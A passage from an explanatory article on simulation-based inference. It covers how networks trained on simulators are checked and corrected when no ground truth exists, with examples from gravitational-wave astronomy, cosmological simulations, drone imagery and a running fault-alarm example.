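The numerator comes from the forward model and the prior, and the denominator is the probability that the network gave to that value. In the fault alarm example, half the machines are faulty. Suppose a badly trained model gives a 99% chance of a fault after an alarm. The weights are then 0.45 for "faulty" and 2.5 for "healthy", and applying them corrects the answer to 94.7%.

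The weights also show how good the network's proposals were. If they vary a lot, a few samples carry most of the total weight and the rest contribute little. Kofler, Dax and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Gravitational-Wave Parameter Estimation with Transformers*, applied one network to 48 real mergers and found a median efficiency of 4.2%, so 100,000 proposed samples were equivalent to about 4,200 perfect ones. That is good enough, because producing and correcting 100,000 samples takes under ten minutes.

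Efficiency is much lower in some cases. *Accurate and efficient simulation-based inference for massive black-hole binaries with LISA* (2026) reports an efficiency of 0.05% for one simulated source. *Fortifying gravitational-wave population inference with normalizing flows* (2026) notes that an earlier network in the same family fell to about 0.1% on some real events, which its developers attributed to poor data and to masses near the edge of the prior. When efficiency is very low, physicists at least know to use conventional software instead.

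Importance sampling can't correct errors in the forward model, though, because the weights are calculated from that model. *Eccentricity constraints disfavor single-single capture in nuclear star clusters* (2026), which used a network of this kind for most of its events, describes the corrected result as matching the true posterior under the assumption of Gaussian noise. Real detectors also have glitches, which break that assumption. If a glitch isn't removed, the network and the conventional software can give the same wrong answer. The correction also requires a forward model whose likelihood can be calculated.

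### Several simulators of the same universe

Cosmologists also cannot check a model's answers about the real universe, since there is only one and nobody independently knows its exact properties. But they have several simulators that disagree with one another, and they know the true settings of every simulated universe. This allows a stricter test. Researchers train a network on universes from one simulator, freeze it, and apply it to universes from another, which stands in for reality.

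The simulators produce largely similar results for gravity but different results for gas and galaxies. Exploding stars and black holes blow gas out of galaxies, but these processes are too small to simulate directly, so each simulator uses its own approximate rules. In *The CAMELS-CROCODILE Simulation Suite*, Nagamine, Oku and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that in two simulators, IllustrisTNG and Astrid, about 10% of ordinary matter ends up more than 3 million light years from the dark matter it started beside, compared with about 40% in a third, SIMBA.

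The CAMELS project has run thousands of such simulations, varying the properties of the universe and the strength of these effects. Networks trained on them usually estimate how much matter the universe contains (Ωm) and how clumpy that matter is (σ8).

### The CROCODILE test

Nagamine and colleagues added a new simulator, CROCODILE, with different rules for how stars and black holes push gas around. Other CAMELS researchers had already trained a network on IllustrisTNG simulations from *Learning the Universe with the 2nd Generation of CAMELS* (2026), which vary 35 settings. The network takes the positions of galaxies and their velocities along the line of sight as input. Nagamine and colleagues applied it without retraining to 201 CROCODILE universes, each about 240 million light years across.

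The table gives the root-mean-square error and a measure of overconfidence, which is the squared error divided by the square of the stated uncertainty, averaged over universes. This measure should be about 1 when the uncertainties are right. The averages leave out three extreme cases for each quantity, so they understate the problem.

| | Amount of matter (Ωm) | Clumpiness (σ8) |
|---|---|---|
| Error on new IllustrisTNG universes | 0.035 | 0.093 |
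| Error on all 201 CROCODILE universes | 0.132 | 0.124 |
| Error on the 155 with a familiar number of galaxies | 0.053 | 0.107 |
| Overconfidence, all 201 | 30 | 25 |
| Overconfidence, the 155 | 4.6 | 22 |

Guessing the average value every time would have given an error of about 0.11 for either quantity, so over the full set the network was no better than a constant guess. It also greatly understated its uncertainty, since a ratio of 25 means that errors were typically five times larger than the uncertainty it reported. The network estimated Ωm at between 0.07 and 0.12 for some universes where the true value was between 0.35 and 0.5, and one estimate was below zero, which is physically impossible.

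Most of the failure on Ωm came from 46 universes that contained more galaxies than any in the training set. On the other 155, the error was only 1.5 times what it had been on IllustrisTNG. An overseer could have caught the 46 without ground truth by counting galaxies, even though the network did not flag them.

The σ8 problem is harder to catch, because the network was just as overconfident about universes with numbers of galaxies like those in its training data. Nagamine and colleagues found a likely cause by changing one setting, the number of star particles that each gas particle can produce. This increased the number of galaxies from 5,100 to 9,200 while the true cosmology stayed the same. The network's estimate of σ8 rose from 0.74 to 0.89, about 2.5 times its stated uncertainty, and its estimate of Ωm fell from 0.34 to 0.31. So the network had learned a link between galaxy numbers and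 cosmology that depends on how the simulator makes galaxies.

A smaller test could easily have missed these problems, which appeared only when Nagamine and colleagues varied the settings widely. On 27 CROCODILE universes with the standard settings, the same network had only small biases, and its overconfidence ratios were 1.1 and 1.4, close to ideal.

### What survived a change of simulator

Other networks have done better on simulators they weren't trained on. Baldwin, Genel and Villaescusa-Navarro (2026), in *Inductive Biases in Field-Level Cosmological Inference from Galaxy Catalogs*, trained networks on Astrid and tested them on IllustrisTNG, SIMBA and a fourth simulator, Swift-EAGLE. Using galaxy velocities alone, their networks estimated Ωm with an average error of about 18% on Astrid and 25% on the others. Guessing the average every time would have given an error of more than 40%.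 A network that also used the distances between neighbouring galaxies had errors of about 10% on Astrid and 10% to 17% on the others.

The uncertainties transferred less well than the estimates. For one of the velocity networks, the interval that should contain the true value 68% of the time did so 66% of the time on Astrid but only 49% on one set of IllustrisTNG universes. The networks could not recover σ8 from velocities on any simulator, including Astrid itself. Baldwin and colleagues suspect their simulated volumes are too small to contain the information. So a failure on a new simulator does not always come from the change of simulator, and researchers need to check first that the network works on the simulator it was trained on.

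In *Scaling and Cross-Simulation Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for Cosmic-Web Classification*, Thakkar and Shah (2026) trained networks to tell whether each galaxy sits in an empty region, a sheet, a filament or a dense knot of the web that matter forms across the universe. The correct answers come from the simulated dark matter, which the networks never receive. Thakkar and Shah trained on each of three simulators and tested on 300 unseen universes containing 174,487 galaxies. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a class's galaxies that the network finds with how often it is right when it names that class. One of the best networks scored between 0.65 and 0.68 on new universes from its own simulator, and never below 0.62 on universes from another. On IllustrisTNG universes, the version trained on SIMBA did slightly better than the version trained on IllustrisTNG.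 But performance across simulators was moderate, and the score for galaxies in empty regions was only about 0.50.

Across these tests, predictions of the amount of matter and the type of surroundings transferred fairly well, but predictions of clumpiness did not. The successful networks may have relied on features governed mostly by gravity. Velocities respond directly to the pull of matter, so they depend less on disputed rules about gas than the number of galaxies does.

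That can't be the whole explanation, because the network that failed on CROCODILE also used positions and velocities. The range of the training data matters too. Baldwin and colleagues chose Astrid partly because its universes vary so much in how many galaxies they contain. Nagamine and colleagues describe a similar pattern in 2023 tests, where a network trained on Astrid worked on other simulators but networks trained on IllustrisTNG or SIMBA did not. The failure on CROCODILE looks much milder when the number of galaxies stays within the training range. The error is then 1.5 times larger than before, which is comparable to the rise from 10% to as much as 17% that Baldwin and colleagues count as a success, although the two papers measure error differently.

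Researchers could also remove the disputed information before training. Lahiry, Bayer and Villaescusa-Navarro (2025), in *Interpreting Cosmological Information from Neural Networks in the Hydrodynamic Universe*, blurred out structures with wavelengths below about 1.5 million light years in IllustrisTNG maps and lost little accuracy. They suggest such cuts to make inference more robust. But the disputed effects reach much larger scales. Nagamine and colleagues put their onset at a wavelength of about 75 million light years. Near the cutoff Lahiry and colleagues used, the effects reduce the clumpiness of matter by about 27% in IllustrisTNG but by at most a few percent in CROCODILE. Lahiry and colleagues tested only on IllustrisTNG, so their result doesn't show that a network trained on the blurred maps would transfer.

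The drone and gravitational-wave studies had an easier problem. The shape of an aircraft is known exactly, and general relativity predicts the waveform of a merger very accurately. Researchers could also measure each instrument separately, by examining the camera's image or the detector's noise. Nobody can measure as directly how a simulator's approximate rules for gas differ from the real ones.

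### What agreement between simulators can't show

If a network trained on one simulator fails on a second, its accuracy about the real universe depends on whether the universe resembles the simulator it was trained on. If it succeeds on the second, its answer doesn't depend much on the differences between the two simulators, though both simulators might still be wrong in the same way.

For example, two companies might each build a simulator of the factory's fault alarm using the 5% false-alarm rate from the manufacturer's brochure. A model trained on one simulator would work well on the other. If the real rate is 10%, both simulators are wrong, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

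Nagamine and colleagues warn that the older CAMELS simulators, IllustrisTNG, SIMBA and Astrid, may be less varied than they appear. The three solve the equations for gas in different ways, but their rules for how gas leaves galaxies have a similar structure, and their developers tuned them to match similar observations of nearby galaxies. CROCODILE is a more independent test because its rules for exploding stars come from detailed simulations of the bubbles these explosions create. But it still has the same basic account of gravity and the same resolution as the IllustrisTNG simulations that the network was trained on.

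The tests also leave out the errors and gaps in real observations. Baldwin and colleagues gave their networks the exact velocity of every simulated galaxy. Astronomers have to estimate that velocity from a galaxy's light and a separate, uncertain measurement of its distance, and their surveys miss many faint galaxies. Baldwin and colleagues say their method needs validation under these conditions before anyone applies it to real surveys. A network could pass every cross-simulator test and still fail on real data because of a measurement problem that none of the simulators included.

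### Do synthetic tests pick the right model?

Sometimes an overseer only needs to know which of several models is best, not how accurate each one is. In the experiment with cats and bears, error on generated pictures was a good guide to error on photographs. Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, found more mixed results for models that detect objects in images taken by drones.

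Their first test, finding debris on roads, used 76 real images and 200 synthetic ones. An image generator added debris to real scenes and people then marked where the objects were, so these labels were not known by construction. The generator was also a black box rather than a documented forward model. The second test, detecting people and vehicles, used 1,610 real images from the public VisDrone collection and 446 synthetic images from a different generator. The table shows each model's main score, from 0 to 100. The two tests use different scores, so only numbers within the same test are comparable.

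| Test | Model | Real images | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road debris | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 74.2 | 66.7 |
| Road debris | Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.2 | 44.3 |
| Road debris | LocateAnything-3B | 51.8 | 39.5 |
| Road debris | Rex-Omni | 46.7 | 26.2 |
| People and vehicles | Faster R-CNN | 20.5 | 26.4 |
| People and vehicles | RF-DETR | 19.1 | 39.1 |
| People and vehicles | YOLO11m | 19.0 | 31.4 |
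| People and vehicles | YOLOv8m | 18.3 | 31.2 |

For road debris, the four models ranked in the same order on real and synthetic images. When Zhi and colleagues randomly resampled each set of images 10,000 times, Gemini came first every time, but the order of the other three was less certain. The models also made different kinds of mistakes on synthetic images. Rex-Omni made about 10 false detections per synthetic image, compared with about 2 per real image.

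For people and vehicles, the best model on real images came last on synthetic ones. The real scores were close together, and Zhi and colleagues did not test how much of their order could be due to chance, so the evidence for a true reversal is weaker than it looks. The synthetic scenes also differed in content from the VisDrone images, showing things like fires, illegal fishing and street vending.

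In a separate comparison with real images of the same kinds of scene, Zhi and colleagues found that the synthetic images had far too few small objects. They set the size cutoff so that a quarter of the objects in the real water-rescue images fell below it, but only 0.35% of those in the synthetic images did. They do not claim that this caused the change in ranking.

The size of the gaps between models helps explain the different outcomes. Switching from real to synthetic images changed some models' road-debris scores more than others', but these changes differed by at most 13 points. Gemini led by 20 points on real images, so no other model could overtake it. In the second test, the changes differed by up to 14 points, and the leader was ahead by little more than 1 point. A synthetic test is therefore more useful for identifying a clearly better model than for choosing between two similar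 ones. Even then, the overseer needs some real, labelled images to measure how much the effect of synthetic images varies between models.

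## Can a wrong forward model be noticed without ground truth?

An overseer can notice a wrong forward model without ground truth if the observations it simulates differ from the real ones. Researchers have several tests for this, and some work well. But a wrong forward model can fit the real observations perfectly. In that case, no test on those observations can reveal the error, however many observations the overseer collects.

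### What can be wrong

Rosso and Mayo (2025), in *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference*, describe three kinds of error: a wrong mechanism, a wrong prior, and observations unlike anything in the simulations. For the fault alarm, the mechanism would be wrong if the alarm sounded on 10% of healthy machines but the simulator used 5%. The prior would be wrong if it set the fault rate at 50% when the true rate is 1%. The third error would occur if an alarm signal were twice as strong as any in the simulations.

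These errors often occur together, because a wrong mechanism or a narrow prior can make an observation unfamiliar. Rosso and Mayo give the example of a flood simulator that may describe extreme winds badly because it was tuned to past storms. When a rare Category 5 hurricane arrives, a network trained on that simulator can be confident and still greatly underestimate the peak water level. They call this a "silent failure" because the network's output contains no warning.

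A wrong prior isn't strictly a fault in the forward model, but it can do similar damage. Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, therefore define misspecification more broadly. They compare the distribution of real observations with that of simulated ones, which depends on both the mechanism and the prior. This is practical because an overseer without ground truth has nothing else to compare, but a failed test doesn't show whether the mechanism or the prior is wrong.

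### Why the network's answer may not be a posterior at all

Conventional software with a wrong forward model still gives a well-defined answer, the posterior that the wrong model implies. But Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues (2026) warn in *BayesFlow 2* that if real observations differ enough from the simulated ones, a trained network's output may not follow from Bayes' rule under any coherent model.

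For example, suppose the fault alarm sends a signal of 0 when silent and 1 when it sounds, and half the machines in the simulation are faulty. A simple network whose log-odds are a straight line in the signal can learn both correct probabilities of a fault, 9.5% for a signal of 0 and 94.7% for a signal of 1. Now suppose a damaged alarm sends a signal of 2. The forward model gives this signal zero probability whether the machine is faulty or healthy, so Bayes' rule is undefined. The first network outputs 99.97%. Another network might treat every signal above 0.5 as an ordinary alarm and output 94.7%. Both networks are perfect on the synthetic pairs, so training gives no reason to prefer either.

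Observations that are possible but rare cause a milder version of this problem. Schmitt and colleagues explain that these observations barely affect the average training penalty, so a network can be inaccurate on them even after training seems to have finished.

They measured the effect using a standard psychological model of how long people take to make simple choices. They replaced 10% of the simulated response times with very fast guesses, very slow responses, or a mixture. Then they compared the network's posterior with the one that conventional software computed from the same forward model, using a distance that is zero when the two agree. The median distance was 0.25 for clean data, 0.55 with slow responses, 1.90 with the mixture and 2.66 with fast guesses. Both methods used the same wrong forward model, so these distances measure only the network's departure from Bayes' rule, not the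 additional error from the forward model itself.

This also weakens a common check, in which researchers simulate new observations from the network's posterior and compare them with the real one. Deistler and colleagues recommend it for finding gross misfits, but note that a posterior concentrated on the single best-fitting value could pass perfectly. Schmitt and colleagues object that the check relies on the posterior in doubt. Tests that examine the observation before the network infers a posterior from it avoid this problem.

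### Comparing ranges and densities

The simplest test is to check whether each real measurement falls within the range of simulated values. In the CAMELS tests, checking the number of galaxies this way would have exposed the worst failures. But checking one measurement at a time misses unusual combinations. Suppose a simulator produces machines that are either slow and cool or fast and hot. A slow, hot machine would pass the checks on speed and temperature, even though the simulator never produces one.

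Real data can have this problem too. *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (Pierre, Régaldo-Saint Blancard and colleagues, 2025) describes each galaxy catalogue by 3,677 numbers. In a plot of the last three principal components, which are combinations of those numbers that vary little across the simulations, the real catalogue lay clearly outside the simulated ones.

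A stronger test fits a density model to the simulated observations, which gives common combinations a high score and rare ones a low score. If the real observation scores far below nearly all the simulated ones, the simulator is probably wrong. This test should catch the slow, hot machine. Deistler and colleagues point out that an overseer can run both tests before training a network to invert the simulator.

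However, the density test scores observations one at a time, so it can miss an error that shows only in how often each kind of observation occurs. If the alarm sounded on half of a factory's machines when the forward model predicted 6%, every machine would still pass, because a single alarm is not unusual. To find this error, the overseer has to compare whole collections of observations.

### Measuring distance in a learned summary

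Schmitt and colleagues compare collections using summaries that a network learns. One network compresses each set of observations into a few numbers, and a second network turns those numbers into a posterior. An extra training penalty makes the summaries of simulated data follow a standard bell curve. The test then measures how far the summaries of real data are from the simulated ones, using the *maximum mean discrepancy*:

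distance² = average similarity(real, real) + average similarity(simulated, simulated) − 2 × average similarity(real, simulated)

Similarity here is a score that is highest for identical summaries and falls towards zero as they move apart. If the two collections have the same distribution, the three averages cancel out. With finite data, some distance remains by chance, so the overseer also computes the distance for many simulated collections of the same size as the real one. Setting the threshold so that only 5% of these distances exceed it gives a 5% rate of false warnings.

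In the experiment on response times, this distance rose in the same order as the network's error: 0.45 for clean data, 1.18 with slow responses, 2.33 with the mixture and 2.68 with fast guesses. In another experiment, on a tumour simulator, the test almost always detected that 75% of the cells were subject to a kind of cell death that the simulator left out.

The errors the test can detect depend on what information the summary keeps. Schmitt and colleagues trained networks to estimate two averages from datasets of 100 noisy measurements each. A summary of two numbers is enough for that task, but with it the test detected only a wrong prior and missed errors in the noise. With four numbers, the test detected both.

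They also give an exact example of an error that a summary hides. In the forward model, two measurements of the same quantity each have a noise variance of 2, but the real variances are 1 and 3. A network that needs only the average will keep only that. The noise in the average has a variance of 1 in both cases, since (2 + 2)/4 = (1 + 3)/4 = 1. The summaries of real and simulated data therefore have identical distributions.

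Schmitt and colleagues note that the two-number network's estimates suffered little from the errors that the test missed. However, they measured only the posterior's average, not its width. If the real noise in their setup had twice the assumed standard deviation, the averages would still be roughly right, but the network's 95% intervals would contain the true value only about 67% of the time. An overseer would get almost no warning of this from the two-number summary. Overseers who rely on the stated uncertainty therefore need a richer summary than the estimate requires. But a richer summary can make the estimates worse, as happened with the four-number network when the noise was wrong.

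Detection also depends on the amount of real data. Schmitt and colleagues trained a network on a model of COVID-19 in Germany, then generated data from three versions of the model that each lacked one component. With a single time series, the test detected the missing component 99.8%, 79% or 63% of the time, depending on the component. With five time series, it almost always detected it. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) likewise reports that a different test became more sensitive with more data, and less sensitive when there were many latent quantities to estimate.

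The real German data from March and April 2020 passed the test, and Schmitt and colleagues conclude that their forward model was well specified for that period. This conclusion seems too strong, because the German data were only one time series, and with one series the test had missed one of the three errors 37% of the time.

A large distance is a good reason to distrust an answer, but it doesn't measure how wrong the answer is. In the paper's last experiment, a network trained on the digits 0 to 4 inferred handwriting style from images of digits. In the version where the network also received the digit's label, familiar digits in ordinary styles had a distance of 0.026 and an error of 0.124. Extreme styles of familiar digits had a distance of 0.165 and an error of 0.896. The digit 9, which was not in the training data, had a much larger distance of 2.47 but a smaller error of 0.693.

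### Estimating the probability of the observation

If the overseer can calculate the likelihood, importance sampling provides a more direct test. It estimates the *evidence*, which is the probability that the forward model and prior together give to the real observation. Dax, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, obtain it by averaging the weights that they use to correct the network's answer:

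p(x) ≈ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n

For the badly trained network that gives a 99% chance of a fault after an alarm, the weights were 0.45 for "faulty" and 2.5 for "healthy". The network proposes "faulty" 99% of the time, so the average weight is 0.475. This is exactly the probability of an alarm when half the machines are faulty (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.05), so the average weight gives the correct evidence even though the network's answer was wrong.

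The evidence for a complicated observation, such as thousands of detector readings, is tiny even if the forward model is correct. It becomes informative when the overseer compares it with the evidence for simulated observations, or for the same observation under another forward model.

Low sampling efficiency is also a warning that the forward model may be wrong. Dax and colleagues analysed 42 black-hole mergers with two waveform models and found median efficiencies of 10.9% and 4.4%. The efficiency fell to about 0.001% on data containing a detector glitch and no signal, and to about 0.01% on inputs they altered to mislead the network. Masses near the edge of the prior can also cause low efficiency, so it doesn't always mean the forward model is wrong.

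*Accelerated inference of microlensed gravitational waves with machine learning* (2025) shows two further limits. It took a network trained on ordinary signals and tested it on simulated signals that the gravity of an intervening object had distorted. For one of them, the efficiency dropped to about 0.0001%, leaving the equivalent of a single useful sample. The drop was a clear warning, but it also made the estimate of the evidence unreliable, just when the overseer would want to use it. Weakly distorted or faint signals may cause no such drop. In one such case the estimates were not badly biased, but small biases can still matter to someone who combines many signals, as with the biased pressure gauge, for which the efficiency would also be high.

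### Two diagnostics from galaxy surveys

Pierre and colleagues had only one real observation, a catalogue of more than 100,000 galaxies from the BOSS survey. They describe two diagnostics for this situation, both of which had revealed problems in an earlier analysis of the survey.

One check is to change the simulator, as in the CAMELS tests. The researchers applied networks trained on one simulator to catalogues with known settings from two others, and found biased estimates of how clumpy matter is. The real universe may differ from the training simulator by more than the other simulators do, so failing this test is a bad sign for estimates from real data.

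The other diagnostic compares the posteriors of several networks, so it needs no second simulator. The researchers train networks with different architectures, keep those that do about equally well on held-back synthetic pairs, and give them all the real observation. The posteriors should be similar if the observation is familiar but may differ widely if it is unfamiliar, as when the two networks gave 94.7% and 99.97% for the damaged alarm. On the BOSS catalogue, three networks gave clearly different posteriors. Pierre and colleagues score the disagreement by averaging the Kullback–Leibler divergence over all pairs of networks, then compare it with the usual score for simulated catalogues.

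An overseer needs both diagnostics, because they can give different results. When Pierre and colleagues discarded just under half of the numbers, the ones that differed most between simulators, the estimates became much more consistent across simulators. But the networks still gave conflicting estimates for the real catalogue.

Agreement between networks is weaker evidence than disagreement. Networks that ignore the observation and return the prior will agree perfectly. Well-trained networks will also agree perfectly if a wrong forward model happens to produce observations that resemble real ones.

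### Testing on the forward model's own data

Designers usually check whether training worked by testing the network on synthetic pairs held back from training. In *Assessing the robustness of amortized simulation-based inference to transient noise* (2026), a briefly trained network failed such a test and a fully trained one was almost perfectly calibrated. The test is incomplete even for this purpose. Deistler and colleagues note that a network that always returns the prior will pass the usual calibration checks.

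A test on held-back simulated data can't show whether the forward model is right, because the data come from that same model. In the fault alarm example, 94.7% of the simulated alarms in such a test would come from faulty machines, whether the real false-alarm rate was 5%, 10% or 40%.

Researchers on inverse problems call this the *inverse crime*. Wirgin (2004), in *The inverse crime*, traces the term to David Colton and Rainer Kress, who warned that test data must come from a program unconnected to the one that does the inversion. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, on making images of a body's interior from electrical measurements, recommends using the same model only as a first check for faults in the program, and then generating test data with an independent forward model, or at least dividing the body into a different and much finer mesh.

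Changing the mesh provides a fairly weak independent check. *AdjointFlow* (2026), for example, trained on simulated waves from a highly accurate numerical method and tested on waves from less accurate ones. This shows whether the network depends on one program's rounding and approximation errors. But all the programs solve the same equations, so the test can't reveal physics that the equations leave out.

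Wirgin thinks the ban goes too far, because testing on the same model can reveal that a problem has several solutions. His example is finding the position of a mirror from the wave it reflects. Even with a perfect forward model, positions half a wavelength apart give identical reflections. A second measurement at another frequency rules out some of these positions. If the positions that fit one frequency are 2 centimetres apart and those that fit the other are 3 centimetres apart, the positions that fit both are 6 centimetres apart. That may be enough to locate the mirror if someone already knows roughly where it is.

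### An error that no test on the alarms can find

The fault alarm has a similar ambiguity, and this one involves the forward model itself. Suppose the overseer believes that 1% of machines are faulty and that the false-alarm rate is 5%. In a factory with 10,000 machines, about 585 alarms should sound. Instead 1,080 do, or 10.8%. The gap is far too large to be chance, so something is wrong. But the alarms don't show whether it is the false-alarm rate or the share of faulty machines, because both affect the total:

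share of alarms = 0.90 × share faulty + false-alarm rate × (1 − share faulty)

Each row of the table gives a share of alarms of exactly 10.8%.

| Share of machines that are faulty | False-alarm rate | Chance of a fault after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.8% | 0% |
| 1% | 10% | 8% |
| 6.8% | 5% | 57% |
| 12% | 0% | 100% |

An overseer who trusts the documented false-alarm rate of 5% will conclude that 6.8% of machines are faulty and that an alarm means a 57% chance of a fault. With 6.8% as the new prior, the forward model predicts the observed alarm rate of 10.8% exactly, so it will pass every test that compares real and simulated alarms. But if the false-alarm rate has really risen to 10% and only 1% of machines are faulty, an alarm means an 8% chance of a fault. Counting alarms on a million more machines would measure the alarm rate more precisely, but it wouldn't show which explanation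 is right.

As long as the overseer can adjust the prior, some share of faulty machines will explain any share of alarms between 5% and 90%, so only a share outside that range could prove this forward model wrong. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) makes the related general point that knowing the gap between real and simulated observations isn't enough to tell whether anyone can meaningfully correct the posterior.

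### What extra information would settle it

A second instrument could distinguish between the explanations. Suppose a vibration sensor detects 80% of faulty machines and wrongly flags 2% of healthy ones, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the alarm's. The overseer uses the sensor to check the machines whose alarms sounded. The sensor will flag about 8.5% of these machines if 1% of all machines are faulty, and about 46% if 6.8% are faulty. This works only if the two instruments' mistakes are unrelated, which would not be true of two alarms that share a circuit.

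A record of something that affects the alarm but not the faults could also help. If damp weather causes false alarms, the alarm rate will rise on damp days even though faults are no more common. *MA-SBI* (2026) uses extra information of this kind, which must predict the simulator's error but not the simulator's output. In its test on COVID-19 data, the extra information accounted for about 75% of the variation in the error. In the factory, someone would still have to argue that damp doesn't cause faults.

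Checking a few real cases is often most efficient. If the overseer opens ten randomly chosen machines whose alarms have sounded, about one should be faulty under the 8% explanation and about six under the 57% explanation. If the overseer chooses the 57% explanation when three or more are faulty, and the 8% explanation otherwise, the choice will be wrong less than 5% of the time, whichever explanation is true. Opening ten silent machines would be almost useless, because fewer than 1% of silent machines are faulty under either explanation.

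If nobody can recognise a fault even in an open machine, the overseer can still estimate the false-alarm rate by intervening. Suppose that replacing a certain part always removes the fault. Engineers could replace it in 500 randomly chosen machines, without knowing which were faulty, and then count the alarms. Before the replacement, about 54 of those machines would sound an alarm. Afterwards all 500 are healthy, so about 50 will sound if the false-alarm rate is 10% and about 25 if it is 5%. The repair must not change the alarm itself, or the engineers would be measuring the false-alarm rate of a different instrument.

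## What can be done when the forward model is known to be imperfect?

An overseer can often get better answers from a forward model with known faults. Some repairs need only more simulation, some need real observations without answers, and the most reliable ones need real cases with known answers. Repairs that don't use known answers rely instead on assumptions about how the forward model is wrong. If those assumptions are false, the repaired model can be as confidently wrong as the original.

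### Varying the uncertain settings

If nobody knows a simulator's settings exactly, the designer can vary them during training, a technique roboticists call *domain randomisation*. For each synthetic pair, the designer draws a latent value from the prior, draws the uncertain settings from chosen ranges, and runs the simulator. The network never receives the settings, so it has to learn to infer the latent value without them.

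The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes early work that used randomised synthetic images to train networks that could locate real objects. A later version widens or shifts the ranges of randomisation automatically during training. Randomisation is still standard. *SimVLA* (2026), a system for controlling a mobile robot in a kitchen, varies the camera, the kitchen, the objects' physical properties and appearance, the robot's dynamics and the lighting. For example, objects weigh from 100 to 500 grams and can be any colour.

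How often the simulator redraws a setting matters as much as the setting's range. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compares drawing settings once per episode with drawing them at every step. The biased pressure gauge from earlier shows why the choice could matter. After 10,000 readings, its interval was only 0.02 noise units either side of the average, much less than the bias of 0.1. Suppose the designer now adds a random bias of about the right size to the simulator. If the simulator draws one bias per machine, the interval widens to 0.20 either side and contains the true value. If it draws a new bias for every reading, the biases average out and the interval stays at 0.02.

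Varying the settings adds the assumption that the real ones lie within the chosen ranges. If the gauge's real bias is half the noise's standard deviation, the wider interval misses the true value too. *Physical AI* points out that even automatic randomisation covers only the settings someone chose to vary. If the formula for a falling feather leaves out air resistance, varying gravity or measurement error will not add it.

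The code also has to do what the designer intended. *Aero Hand Open* (2026) describes a robot hand trained to handle a simulated cube. The program was meant to vary the cube's friction and mass, but it drew random values for both and then overwrote them, so every simulated cube had a friction of 0.3 and a mass of 69.2 grams. The paper reports this and claims no robustness to either property.

Randomising over a wide range also gives up accuracy in return for good average performance, as *Physics Filtering Favors the Generalization of Robot Learning* (2026) notes. Suppose 1% of machines are faulty and the designer knows only that the false-alarm rate is between 5% and 10%. A model trained across that range gives an 11% chance of a fault after an alarm, but the right answer is 15% if the false-alarm rate is 5%, and 8% if it is 10%. Measuring the setting is better where possible. In the drone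 study, matching the simulated camera effects to one real image helped more than adding generic blur and noise.

### Keeping what several simulators share

When experts disagree about the simulator itself, the designer can train on several simulators and discard whatever distinguishes them. Jo, Genel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robustness Across Cosmological Simulation Models Illustristing, SIMBA, Astrid, and Eagle*, did this with maps of hydrogen gas from two CAMELS simulators, IllustrisTNG and SIMBA. Their training repeats four steps:

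1. One network compresses each map into a list of numbers.
2. A second network uses the list to estimate the amount of matter (Ωm) and its clumpiness (σ8), with uncertainties.
3. A third network, the classifier, uses the same list to guess which simulator produced the map.
4. The first two networks change to reduce the loss below, and then the classifier changes to guess better.

loss = error in the estimates and uncertainties − β × classifier's penalty + γ × information kept about the map

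The minus sign rewards the first network for confusing the classifier, and the last term rewards it for discarding detail. The weights β and γ set the strength of these two rewards.

The method worked as intended on the training simulators, lowering the classifier's score from 0.97 to 0.53, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Jo and colleagues then tested the networks on two simulators they had not trained on, Astrid and EAGLE. The table gives the relative error for the networks they selected as best and the average error over many training runs.

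| Quantity and simulator | Best network, ordinary | Best network, shared features | Average, ordinary | Average, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ωm, Astrid | 14.1% | 10.9% | 15.7% | 14.1% |
| Ωm, EAGLE | 18.3% | 16.3% | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| σ8, Astrid | 20.2% | 10.7% | 14.5% | 12.8% |
| σ8, EAGLE | 12.9% | 9.2% | 12.7% | 11.8% |

The selected networks make the method look better than it usually is. On average the gains are small, and the error for Ωm on EAGLE went up. The more convincing improvement is in the bias of σ8, which fell on average from 0.13 to 0.02 on Astrid and from 0.09 to 0.02 on EAGLE. However, accuracy fell on the training simulators, where the selected network's error for σ8 rose from 4–5% to 7–8%.

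This method assumes that whatever the simulators share is also true of the real universe. If they share a mistake, as when two companies copy the same false-alarm rate from a brochure, the classifier can't use it to tell the simulators apart, so the network keeps it. The method may also discard something true that only one simulator gets right. β and γ are hard to choose, too. As Jo and colleagues increased them, accuracy on Astrid and EAGLE improved and then got worse, so finding the best values requires another simulator with known answers.

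### Translating real observations into simulated ones

Real observations are often plentiful even when their answers are unknown. The obvious way to use them, training the network to represent real and simulated observations alike, can destroy the information needed to infer the answers, because the network could meet that objective by giving every observation the same representation.

Jang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Preserving Domain Transfer with Unlabeled Data in Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference*, try to prevent this with a method called SPIN:

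1. Train one translator to make simulated observations look real, and another to make real ones look simulated. Two further networks try to spot the translations.
2. Take a synthetic pair, translate its observation into the real style and back again, and penalise the translators if the inference network can no longer recover the latent value.
3. Train the inference network on both the original and the twice-translated observations.
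4. Translate each new real observation into the simulated style and infer the latent value from the result.

They tested SPIN on four problems, two of which use physical devices. In a small wind tunnel, the network infers the angle of a hatch from air pressure. In a light tunnel, it infers a lamp's colour and how much two polarising filters dim the light. The other two problems, a pendulum and an epidemic, use simulated stand-ins for real cases. The table shows the error on the real or stand-in cases. The "Matching only" method makes the summaries of real and simulated data similar.

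| Problem | Simulation only | Matching only | SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with unmodelled friction | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Wind tunnel | 7.8 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Light tunnel | 66 | 58 | 35 |
| Epidemic with late weekend reports | 0.059 | 0.058 | 0.059 |

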